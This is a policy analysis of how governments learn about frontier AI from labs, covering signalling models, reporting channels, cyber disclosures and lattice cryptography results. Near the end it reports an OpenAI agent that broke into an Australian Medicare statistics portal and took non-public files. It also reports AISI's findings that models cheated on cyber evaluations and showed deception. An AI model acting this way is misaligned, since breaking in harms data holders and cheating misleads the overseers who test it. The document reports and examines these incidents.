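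Rewards for reporting can backfire in the same model. A lab whose only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would also hurt it will warn only when the warning reduces the overall risk. Publicity, subsidies or legal protection give it another reason, so it may warn even when the warning increases the risk. With a large enough reward, Ding's rival accelerates after every warning, and the warnings make an accident more likely even though they are all true.

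Privacy can make a lab less candid when nobody can verify its claims. Wolitzky notes that a speaker who wants one audience to believe a higher figure and another to believe a lower one may have to tell the truth when both are listening. A lab that talks to investors and regulators separately can slant its answers in opposite directions. The case for confidentiality is therefore stronger for test results and software flaws than for a lab's general assurances about itself.

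Officials can also ask several labs. In theory, two labs with different biases can together reveal everything, if the question has at least two dimensions and each lab reports on a part where it has nothing to gain. This requires their biases to point in different directions, so two labs that both want lighter regulation do not correct each other on that subject, though they may be quite informative about each other's products. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) found that where proving a claim is costly, a speaker may reveal less because others are also revealing, and the listener can end up worse off than with fewer speakers. The paper did not find this danger where the cost falls on concealing or falsifying information, so penalties for concealment look safer than requirements that make honest disclosure expensive.

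### When reputation keeps a lab honest

A lab and an agency usually expect to deal with each other again. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who is unsure of a speaker's motives and can judge them only by the speaker's conduct. The speaker becomes credible by providing accurate and valuable information over time, which can sustain a long partnership without a binding contract. But the speaker may eventually benefit from using that reputation to mislead the listener.

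A calculation simpler than Sobel's models shows what this depends on. Suppose that being trusted is worth V to a lab in every period from the next one on, and that the lab values each period at a fraction δ (the discount factor) of the one before. Future trust is then worth δV/(1−δ) today. A single deception would gain the lab G. The agency detects it with probability p, and if it does, it never trusts the lab again. Honesty pays if

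p × δV/(1−δ) > G

With a discount factor of δ = 0.9 and V = 1, future trust is worth 9. If the deception would gain the lab 5, the chance of detection must exceed 5/9, or about 56%, to deter it. This threshold depends heavily on how much the lab values the future. At a discount factor of 0.95, future trust is worth 19 and a 27% chance of detection is enough. At 0.8, it is worth only 4, and even certain detection would not deter the lab. A lab might discount the future that heavily if it expected an election to replace the officials it deals with, or if it thought one product launch would determine whether it succeeds or fails.

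A lab's record of accurate reports on routine matters is weak evidence about a report on which billions of dollars depend, because a lab that planned to deceive officials later would build up the same record. Accurate reports are better evidence when the lab stood to gain from lying at the time. Reputation works best as a check on claims about systems already on sale, where officials need it least. Thousands of outsiders test those systems, so false claims about their abilities tend to come out. When a system stays inside the company, the chance that a lie is discovered may be close to zero, and then no value of future trust is high enough to deter lying.

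A reputation for expertise has a different effect from one for honesty. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2002) found in *Professional Advice* that experts who aim to look well informed can credibly send at most two messages, which convey the direction of what they know but not its strength. So even without a commercial motive, a lab economist who wants to look clever might reliably tell a labour ministry that job losses will be higher than it expects, but not how much higher.

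### Where the theory fits labs badly

Unlike the speaker in Crawford and Sobel's model, a lab often does not know the truth. OpenAI's engineers, for example, dismissed two flaws in their agent that turned out to be serious. An official who corrects for a lab's bias can still be misled by its honest mistakes. Labs also decide how much to find out. Ding notes that compulsory reporting may change which internal evaluations companies run, and a lab that must hand over every bad result has some reason to look for fewer. Reputation is also harder to use as a check on lying, because an agency that discovers a false statement has to judge whether the lab lied or was wrong. If it punishes both equally, labs will avoid saying anything definite.

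The theory also assumes that a lab is a single speaker whose bias the listener knows. In practice, a safety researcher and a sales director may want officials to believe different things, and an outsider can only estimate the lab's bias. The theory further assumes that the speaker can influence the listener only through the message, whereas labs can also help officials with drafting and analysis.

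The most important mismatch is that the bias b measures how far the lab's preferences are from the official's, not from the public's. An agency that has come to share a lab's outlook would have a small b and hear precise, candid reports, and it would then choose the rule the lab wanted. The free flow of information is therefore poor evidence that a relationship serves the public.

### What trust can and cannot replace

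A government can trust a lab without checking every report, because the risk of being caught can deter the lab from deceiving it. In the example above, an agency could keep the lab honest by verifying six reports in ten, as long as the lab could not predict which ones. But the government still needs to be able to check, because a lab that cannot be caught loses nothing by deception.

Friendliness also doesn't reduce b, which depends on what each side wants done about the risk. Changing the lab's interests would reduce it. For example, if the lab were liable for accidents, it would bear more of the harm and so want rules closer to the ones the official wants.

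Officials can sometimes do better by limiting a lab's choices than by asking for its opinion. Wolitzky gives the best such limit for the uniform, quadratic case. Adapted to a lab that wants lax rules, it is a minimum strictness equal to the bias b, above which the lab may choose for itself. The lab then acts on everything it knows, and for most levels of risk its choice is too lax by exactly b. At a bias of 0.2, the official's average squared error is 0.029, less than half of what remains after the best possible conversation. At 0.25, where talk conveys nothing, it is 0.042 instead of 0.083. But the official has to promise in advance not to tighten the rule after seeing the lab's choice, since a lab that expected a correction would choose an even laxer rule to allow for it. A statute can make that promise more believable than an official's word. The arrangement also relies on the lab knowing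 its own risks, since even a trusted lab cannot disclose what it has not discovered.

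## Through which channels do governments learn about frontier AI?

How far officials can check a lab's claims depends on the channel. The channels range from a chief executive's visit, which commits nobody to anything, to European law, which lets officials demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses.

| Channel | Who learns | When | Power to check | Who else may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
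| Executives' briefings | Officials and lawmakers whom the lab meets | When the lab chooses | None | Anyone the listeners tell |
| White House Accord | Company boards, and the government indirectly | From early 2027 | Auditors whom the company hires | Whoever the company decides |
| Testing agreements | CAISI and AISI | Before and after release | The agency's own tests | Partner institutes, and the public if the agency publishes |
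| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA and other federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Classified tests | Few people, under nondisclosure terms |
| California and New York laws | State agencies | After incidents, and every quarter | Fines, but no right to test | The public sees some documents |
| EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office | From training onwards | Demands for documents, evaluations and fines | Mostly other authorities |

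### Briefings by executives

In July 2026 OpenAI said that its chief executive, Sam Altman, would brief the Trump administration and members of Congress on its next models and their effects on work (Claims Journal, *OpenAI’s Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* includes a video report of Altman meeting White House advisers.

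Briefings can reach people whom testing agreements do not, such as members of Congress, who have no staff to test models. An executive can also tell them about a system before it is ready for testing. But the lab selects the facts, and its listeners cannot verify them. What they hear may also be no more specific than what the lab would tell a customer. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global public affairs, for example, promised "some really interesting capabilities" for work.

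Briefings also overlap with lobbying. Altman's visit was due as officials were finishing the rules for reviewing models like OpenAI's. The week before, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was meeting policymakers to argue for an independent body that would vet models with the industry's input. In these meetings, officials were therefore hearing forecasts about AI from people who also wanted something from them.

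### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page text with four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

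Those reports go to the board, not to an agency. The Accord therefore mainly helps companies learn about themselves, and it helps officials only if the companies share what they find.

The original text had no dates, but the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies only "will aim to" have their board committees meet by that date, according to the White House wording in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

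The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty, and the companies will choose their own auditors. For now, officials may learn more from the meetings than from the audits. At the December meeting, they also discussed AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography.

### Testing agreements with CAISI and AISI

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* states that the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute would also work with the companies to research ways to measure and reduce risks, and with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The announcement specified no minimum period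 of access and no penalty for withholding a model.

Both renegotiated agreements reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI action plan. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow tests after release, Axios reported. Later tests are useful because developers keep updating their models and users find new ways around safeguards.

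By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. These covered both released and unreleased models, so the total is poor evidence of how early CAISI usually sees a new one. Developers sometimes supplied versions with weaker safeguards so that testers could look for national security risks. SecureWorld's conclusion that every major US frontier lab now takes part is slightly too strong, because Meta was not among the five companies in the May announcement.

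British access began with a promise. In 2023 three leading labs pledged to give the UK government "early or priority access" to their models. Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, pointed out that week that nobody had yet worked out how the pledge would operate. They also doubted that access to a model would give the government enough warning:

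- A lab may have run evaluations that officials lack the skill or capacity to repeat.
- Officials cannot learn some facts by using a model, such as how much computing power went into training it.
- Reports can begin before a model is fully trained, when there is little for officials to test.

Besides finished models, AISI has received material such as the prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards mentioned earlier. It publishes some of its findings. In August 2026 it warned that leading models had shown new levels of deception and autonomous attack, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Publishing lets lawmakers and other governments read results that a private briefing would share only with those attending.

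The lab decides what to submit and when, which is the main weakness of all these agreements. An institute can find flaws in the models it receives, but it has no power to request a model it doesn't know about.

### Executive Order 14409

The order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 gave the leading role in assessing models' cyber abilities to an intelligence agency. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process that works roughly like this:

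1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and determine the threshold for a covered frontier model.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets that threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.
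4. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order rules out "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. It also requires that the access come with protections for the developer, including confidentiality, limits on use and safeguards against insiders stealing the model.

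The 30 days are a maximum, counted back from the release to partners rather than the public release. If a lab plans to give its partners a model on 1 March 2027, officials would get it on 30 January at the earliest, and the lab could give them only one day. An earlier plan would have required a 90-day review, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026).

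The order left the detailed terms to a separate framework, a seven-page document that the government has refused to release, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would exempt open models. 高 adds that officials told companies the exemption for open-weight models applied for the time being.

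Classification creates problems even for companies that want to take part. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model crosses the threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria as it usually can on federal standards. Foreign developers may also hesitate to hand a model to an American spy agency.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. Under the order, several agencies design the benchmark, but the director makes the final determination. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE, assess the evaluation standards. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. The paper also proposes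 that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, as none are public yet. An outside assessor would add time and expense and could plausibly improve the tests, but it would not help with models that developers don't submit.

Ropes & Gray also warns that voluntary terms tend to become requirements in practice once most companies accept them, and the government already has other ways to press a lab. Claims Journal reported that in June 2026 US export controls led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and that OpenAI made significant changes before releasing its GPT-5.6 models because officials asked it to. 高 quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, who calls the arrangement soft compliance, since a company cannot really refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. If she is right, taking part is weak evidence of trust, because a lab could hand over a model for fear of the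 consequences of refusing and volunteer nothing else.

The order also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate fixes for software flaws. Ropes & Gray says someone might later subpoena information given to the clearinghouse, although a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information may give participants some protection.

### State laws

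President Biden's 2023 executive order also required developers to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. The reports had to cover the training, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* notes that the order left open exactly what the reports had to contain. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the main American reporting duties now come from the states.

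California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heavier duties fall on those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These large developers must:

- publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use internally
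- publish a report when they release a new frontier model, with a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk
- send the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, mentioned earlier, to the state's Office of Emergency Services
- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days of discovering them, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

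The duty to report incidents also applies to smaller frontier developers. The confidential reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the state may share incident reports with its legislature and the federal government. California's attorney general can sue a company that breaks the rules. The law gives no official the right to test a model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet produced any reports. Amendments brought its thresholds close to California's. The act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

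More such laws may follow. OpenAI and Anthropic both support a Massachusetts proposal that would have the biggest developers do more to identify catastrophic risks, according to Claims Journal. Fortune (2026) reported that the bipartisan FRONTIER Act in Congress would create a civilian-led federal system to oversee frontier AI.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act goes further than either state law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

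The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model itself. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Enterprise DNA, a data-skills company, notes that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

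A developer can show that it complies by signing the EU's code of practice. Signatories give the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each covered model, explaining the model's risks and why the developer considers them acceptable. The Office must keep trade secrets confidential, so officials may see considerably more than the public. Of the six channels, only this one gives officials both early notice and a legal right to check what a lab says. Because it is recent, there is little record of how officials use it.

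### What the safety frameworks commit labs to

California and the EU both rely on frameworks that the companies write themselves. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied every rival's best practices would have scored only 54%.

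Low marks are partly to be expected in a young field, and the study graded written commitments, so a company may do more than its framework promises. Vague wording is a bigger problem for officials. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. An official reading such a document cannot predict what the company will do or easily show that it broke a commitment.

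The wording of a framework also has legal consequences. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company can also lower its risk of a violation by promising less. Even the full fine would be less than a ten-thousandth of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The maximum European fine is a much stronger incentive for a large company.

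Some companies had also weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification. If a company doesn't list its changes, officials have to compare the versions themselves to find them. The Accord may also improve internal audit, another weak area, where seven of the 12 companies scored zero.

### What researchers wanted labs to report

Proposals for reporting assumed that governments need warning before a model exists. Mulani and Whittlestone suggested that labs write "training run reports" covering the computing power they plan to use, the chips and their location, the model's intended uses, and all evaluations and their results. A lab would send a report at least a month before training, update it during training, and send further versions at least a month before release and again afterwards. The government would have needed only three people for the pilot, a policy manager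 and two technical experts.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), some of whose authors worked at Google DeepMind, proposed a broader system. The table compares what labs would report under that system with what governments received in late 2026.

| What labs would report | What governments receive |
|---|---|
| Current and upcoming training runs | Notices to the EU above 10²⁵ operations, and whatever labs volunteer in the US and UK |
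| Uses of the model and trends in usage | Descriptions of intended uses, but no regular figures on actual use |
| Results of safety evaluations | The agencies' own tests, public summaries in California and model reports in the EU |
| Incidents and near misses | Serious incidents by law, but few near misses |
| Dangerous capabilities | Cyber abilities under the executive order, and wider risks through testing agreements and statutes |
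| Safeguards | Safety frameworks, and tests of some safeguards by CAISI and AISI |
| Internal risk management, including its failures | Plans in the frameworks, while the Accord's audit reports go to company boards |

The gap is widest for information about a lab's ordinary operations, which existing channels convey less well than test results. A lab would have told officials which cloud companies it used for a training run, where the data centres were and which known flaws its software contained. It would also have admitted when it had not adopted a procedure or when one had failed.

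Under the proposal, labs would send commercially sensitive details of training only to governments. They would share reports of risks and safeguards with independent experts in universities and civil society too, and with other developers that contribute reports of their own. Current arrangements mostly exclude those experts, who can read published frameworks and AISI's public findings but not the classified assessments or California's quarterly summaries.

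The proposal also set four standards for a government body that receives sensitive reports: it should be able to keep secrets, understand the information, act on it and remain independent. No American body clearly meets all four. The NSA has the security and the cyber expertise but no power under the order to stop a release. CAISI can test models but cannot compel anything. California's Office of Emergency Services has a legal right to reports, though it mainly handles disasters such as fires and earthquakes.

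A lab that reports a danger while its rivals stay silent can put itself at a disadvantage. One suggested remedy was a bond that each developer would pay in advance and get back gradually as it reported in good faith. Other suggestions were to hide a developer's name from competitors and to protect developers from lawsuits over what they disclosed. Mulani and Whittlestone also raised the idea of liability protection. None of the six channels includes such a bond, and protection from liability remains patchy.

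### What the channels miss

The most serious gap in these channels is models that a lab uses only internally. The executive order's 30-day period counts back from a planned release to partners, so it never starts if the lab plans no such release. CAISI's original agreements covered models that a company would eventually make public. The EU's duties apply to models that a developer puts on the market, so many of them may not apply to a purely internal model.

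SB 53 covers internal use, but the state has to rely on the lab's own summaries. A lab that started using a powerful new model the day after sending a summary could use the model for three months before the next summary was due, unless a reportable incident occurred first. Auditors under the Accord might examine such a model, since the companies have agreed to monitor models during training, but the auditors would report to the board.

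Anyone can test an open-weight model after its release, as CAISI did with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so access before release is particularly valuable to officials, and the federal framework does not provide it.

Officials also hear little about how people use AI once it is on sale. The laws focus on catastrophic harm, and the executive order focuses on hacking. A lab could comply with all of them without telling a labour ministry which tasks its customers have automated. For that information, governments depend mainly on what labs choose to publish or mention in a briefing.

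Legislators also have trouble getting information. Before the White House showed companies its framework in August 2026, five Democratic senators had to write to ask what standards it used to assess models, according to 高. The national cyber director and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries jointly led the administration's work. Someone who wanted to know everything governments had learned about one model might have to ask offices in Washington, Sacramento, London and Brussels, and confidentiality rules would prevent some of them from answering.

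## What does informing governments about cybersecurity involve?

Private contact between labs and governments is easier to justify on cybersecurity than on any other subject. If a lab publishes a flaw in an operating system, attackers can use it until the vendor has written a patch and users have installed it. If the lab tells no one, the flaw stays open until somebody else finds it. Long before frontier AI, security researchers settled on the compromise of telling whoever can fix a flaw before telling the public.

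Governments should be among the first to hear about a security flaw because they know things about attackers that labs do not. An intelligence agency may know, for example, that a foreign service is already using the flaw. But the NSA has a conflict of interest. It breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it may sometimes prefer that a flaw stay unfixed.

An orderly disclosure goes roughly like this:

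1. The lab measures what its model can do, for instance by having it attack a simulated network.
2. The lab decides whom to warn, which may mean a software vendor, other defenders, or one or more governments.
3. It shares the details on terms that limit who may see and use them.
4. The people responsible for the software repair it.
5. The lab publishes what it found.

A model's cyber capabilities are hard to measure accurately. In posts from 2026, AISI reported that an agent's measured ability changes when testers raise the limit on its computing power, and that models had cheated in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. A lab's first estimate could therefore be too low because the test stopped early, or too high because the model cheated. A lab that underestimates its model may not realise it has anything to report.

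### Flaws in a lab's own products

The flaws that CAISI and AISI found in joint testing in 2025 were a simple case because they were in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own products, which the labs could fix without asking anyone.

The testers needed much more access than a customer gets. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits "non-public tooling and safeguard details" from both companies. CyberScoop reports that government researchers also had access to training data and to classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic concluded that deeper access could help testers find more sophisticated flaws, which is a practical reason for labs and governments to build trust.

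NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes the results as "concrete security improvements". All four organisations give similar accounts, but all four took part and had reason to present the work as a success. Neither institute mentions in its statement any advice that a lab rejected. The work is good evidence that government testers can find flaws a lab has missed, but weaker evidence that labs act on everything the testers tell them.

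### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had to deal with flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found in other people's software. The model found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, some of which had gone unnoticed for decades, according to the Bloomberg Government editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that the model could find and exploit flaws on its own better than all but the most skilled human researchers. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public.

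Officials heard about the model before that announcement. A data leak exposed the model's existence on 26 March. Axios reported three days later, according to the news site NCT, that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks "much more likely" in 2026. It is unclear whether those warnings began before the leak. The Miami Herald reported that Anthropic briefed senior officials across the US government on the model's full capabilities before its limited release.

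Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in April that the company had briefed the Trump administration, according to Çelebi (2026). Anthropic had sued the Defense Department the month before. This suggests that an AI company can keep giving security warnings to one part of the government during a serious dispute with another.

The limited release went to defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic (2026), its eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and the company offered up to $100 million in usage credits. These partners maintain software that much of the world runs, so they could fix many flaws at the source. The programme also served Anthropic's commercial interests, because the credits gave some of its most likely customers a long trial of its best model.

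None of the launch partners was a government agency. Some agencies got the model, but the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, still had no access on 21 April, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). CISA helps secure organisations ranging from banks to power plants. The Treasury was also seeking access so it could look for flaws in its own software. By June, CISA was only just getting access, and federal technology leaders were privately complaining that the Office of the National Cyber Director had not properly briefed them on how to use the model, Defense One (2026) reported.

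States may have been further behind. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, dates the limited release to 14 April, a week after it happened. The mistake is small, but it may mean the state was relying on second-hand accounts. Briefings for senior officials in Washington evidently did not reach everyone who would have to defend computer systems.

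AISI tested the model, so officials did not have to rely on Anthropic's account of its skills. AISI found continued improvement on standard hacking puzzles and a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. These results support Anthropic's general claim that the model was unusually capable, though the tests did not cover Anthropic's count of thousands of flaws.

AISI's later tests also show how quickly such a warning goes out of date. By early May it had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations. It also estimated that recent open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than it had measured through most of 2025. If that gap held, models with skills like those of Mythos Preview would be free to download between August and November 2026. Limiting access could therefore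 give defenders a head start of a few months at best.

Executive Order 14409, with its classified benchmark for cyber capabilities, came eight weeks after the announcement. Anthropic also expanded Project Glasswing to more companies and to other countries, and the project now has three tiers of access that security teams can apply for.

### The vulnerability clearinghouse

A model that finds thousands of security flaws creates a problem for the people who have to repair them. Several labs may scan the same popular program and report the same flaw to its maintainers, while nobody scans another program. Some reports will be false alarms, and a small team of volunteers may receive more genuine reports than it can handle.

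The executive order's answer was the Treasury's clearinghouse. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it has three main tasks:

- coordinating scans so that different organisations do not duplicate or obstruct each other's work
- checking that reported vulnerabilities are real
- deciding which repairs are most urgent and helping to distribute them.

AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The order gave the Treasury 30 days, until 2 July 2026, to set up the clearinghouse and directed it to consult the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA.

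There appear to be no published figures on how many flaws the clearinghouse has received or how long repairs took, and no public list of participating companies. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. Totals and average repair times would reveal much less, and they would show whether private reporting leads to repairs. The clearinghouse's existence shows that the government recognized the problem, but without these figures there is no evidence that it has solved it.

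### The lattice cryptography results

Cryptography takes longer to repair than ordinary software. A vendor can fix a bug with an update, but when the mathematics behind a cryptographic method fails, every organisation that relies on it has to switch to another. For this reason, governments are already replacing the methods that a future quantum computer could break. Many of the replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, use lattices, which are grids in many dimensions that are easy to navigate with a secret key and very hard to navigate without one.

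Anthropic had some experience disclosing cryptographic weaknesses. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that Mythos Preview had found a way to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June and coordinated the announcement with them, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum. The advance notice let the designers check the mathematics in private, and they withdrew HAWK 17 hours after the attack became public. No production system used HAWK, so there was nothing to patch.

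The November results concerned more important codes. Anthropic shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) on 16 November 2026, and both sides published on 30 November. *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes CIRG as a newly formed panel of 21 experts. The two weeks gave these outside experts time to assess the claims before publication. The secrecy was imperfect, though, since AI and security researchers had been speculating about a "bombshell" for days.

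The main result is an attack, for use on a quantum computer, against certain "structured" lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives its running time as

n^(poly(k) · log n)

where n is the size of each structured component and k is the number of components. With k fixed, the cost grows roughly like n^(log n), which mathematicians call quasi-polynomial. That is much slower than exponential growth. For example, if n doubles from 256 to 512, a cost of 2ⁿ rises by a factor of 2²⁵⁶, while a cost of n^(log₂ n) rises from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, a factor of only 2¹⁷.

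These figures illustrate how the required computation grows, and the attack itself needs far more. CIRG estimated that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two NIST standards built on structured lattices. Earlier attacks need vastly less computation and are still far beyond practical reach. The new attack also gains most as n increases, but the standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by increasing k.

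The result still matters because the attack exploits the kind of structure that both standards use. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but it is not yet known whether those improvements will make the standards themselves easier to break. The panel advised organisations to continue the move to post-quantum cryptography, choose the highest security level they can support, and design systems so that they can quickly replace one code with another. It also urged NIST to standardise more codes based on different mathematics.

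On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It urged organisations to speed up their transition, starting with the most critical systems. Anthropic was slightly more cautious, still ranking both standards among the strongest available but saying its long-term confidence in structured lattices had fallen.

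Anthropic set a good example with this disclosure by giving experts early notice, publishing the mathematics and leaving the judgement to people outside the company. The disclosure was also fairly easy to make, because the attack endangered nobody's data and publishing it advertised what Anthropic's model could do. NIST could check the result itself, so nobody had to trust Anthropic's account.

CIRG also asked labs for a less flattering record of which systems they tried to break, which ones resisted and how much effort they spent. Failed attacks help a standards agency decide which codes to rely on. Anthropic did report that it had found no better non-quantum attack on any mainstream lattice system.

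### Weaknesses in codes now in use

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers, the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It explained in a release, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems already in use. Agencies in the US, the UK and Australia, along with eight large technology companies, called for faster migration (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

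Officials did not say what the discoveries were, and the timing misled people. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked the advisory to the lattice papers. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that by the next day the warnings had caused enough confusion for experts to urge calm and point out that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, added to the suspense by writing that he had been "briefed on something" and could not give all the details.

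Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) cleared up part of the confusion on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies had reported their findings to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They are not publishing their methods.

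High-trust relationships are meant for sharing this kind of information, since publishing it all at once could have exposed a great deal of private data. Private disclosure gave the government time to prepare guidance and other companies time to make plans. The labs' statement mentions telling only the US government, so it is unclear whether allied governments heard from the labs or from Washington.

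Outsiders cannot verify the discoveries, but there are reasons to believe they are real. British officials have confirmed a previously undisclosed discovery affecting current cryptography. The labs have also acted on it by moving the migration of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, well before Google's target of 2029 and the 2030 deadline for federal agencies. A company that only wanted to advertise its model would have little reason to do such expensive work so early.

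The labs say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but this can't be checked because they are withholding the exact dates of discovery. Keeping the method secret protects the public, but the reason for keeping the dates secret is less obvious, unless they would help attackers work out which models found the weaknesses.

Partial disclosure has its own risks. Attackers now know there is something to find, and Prince told people to assume the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two widely used families of codes. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later, and migrating to a different code will not protect messages they have already copied.

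### The Medicare breach

Labs were much slower to report what their own agents had done. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health research agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament at a senator's request.

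| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and national cyber officials | 92 |
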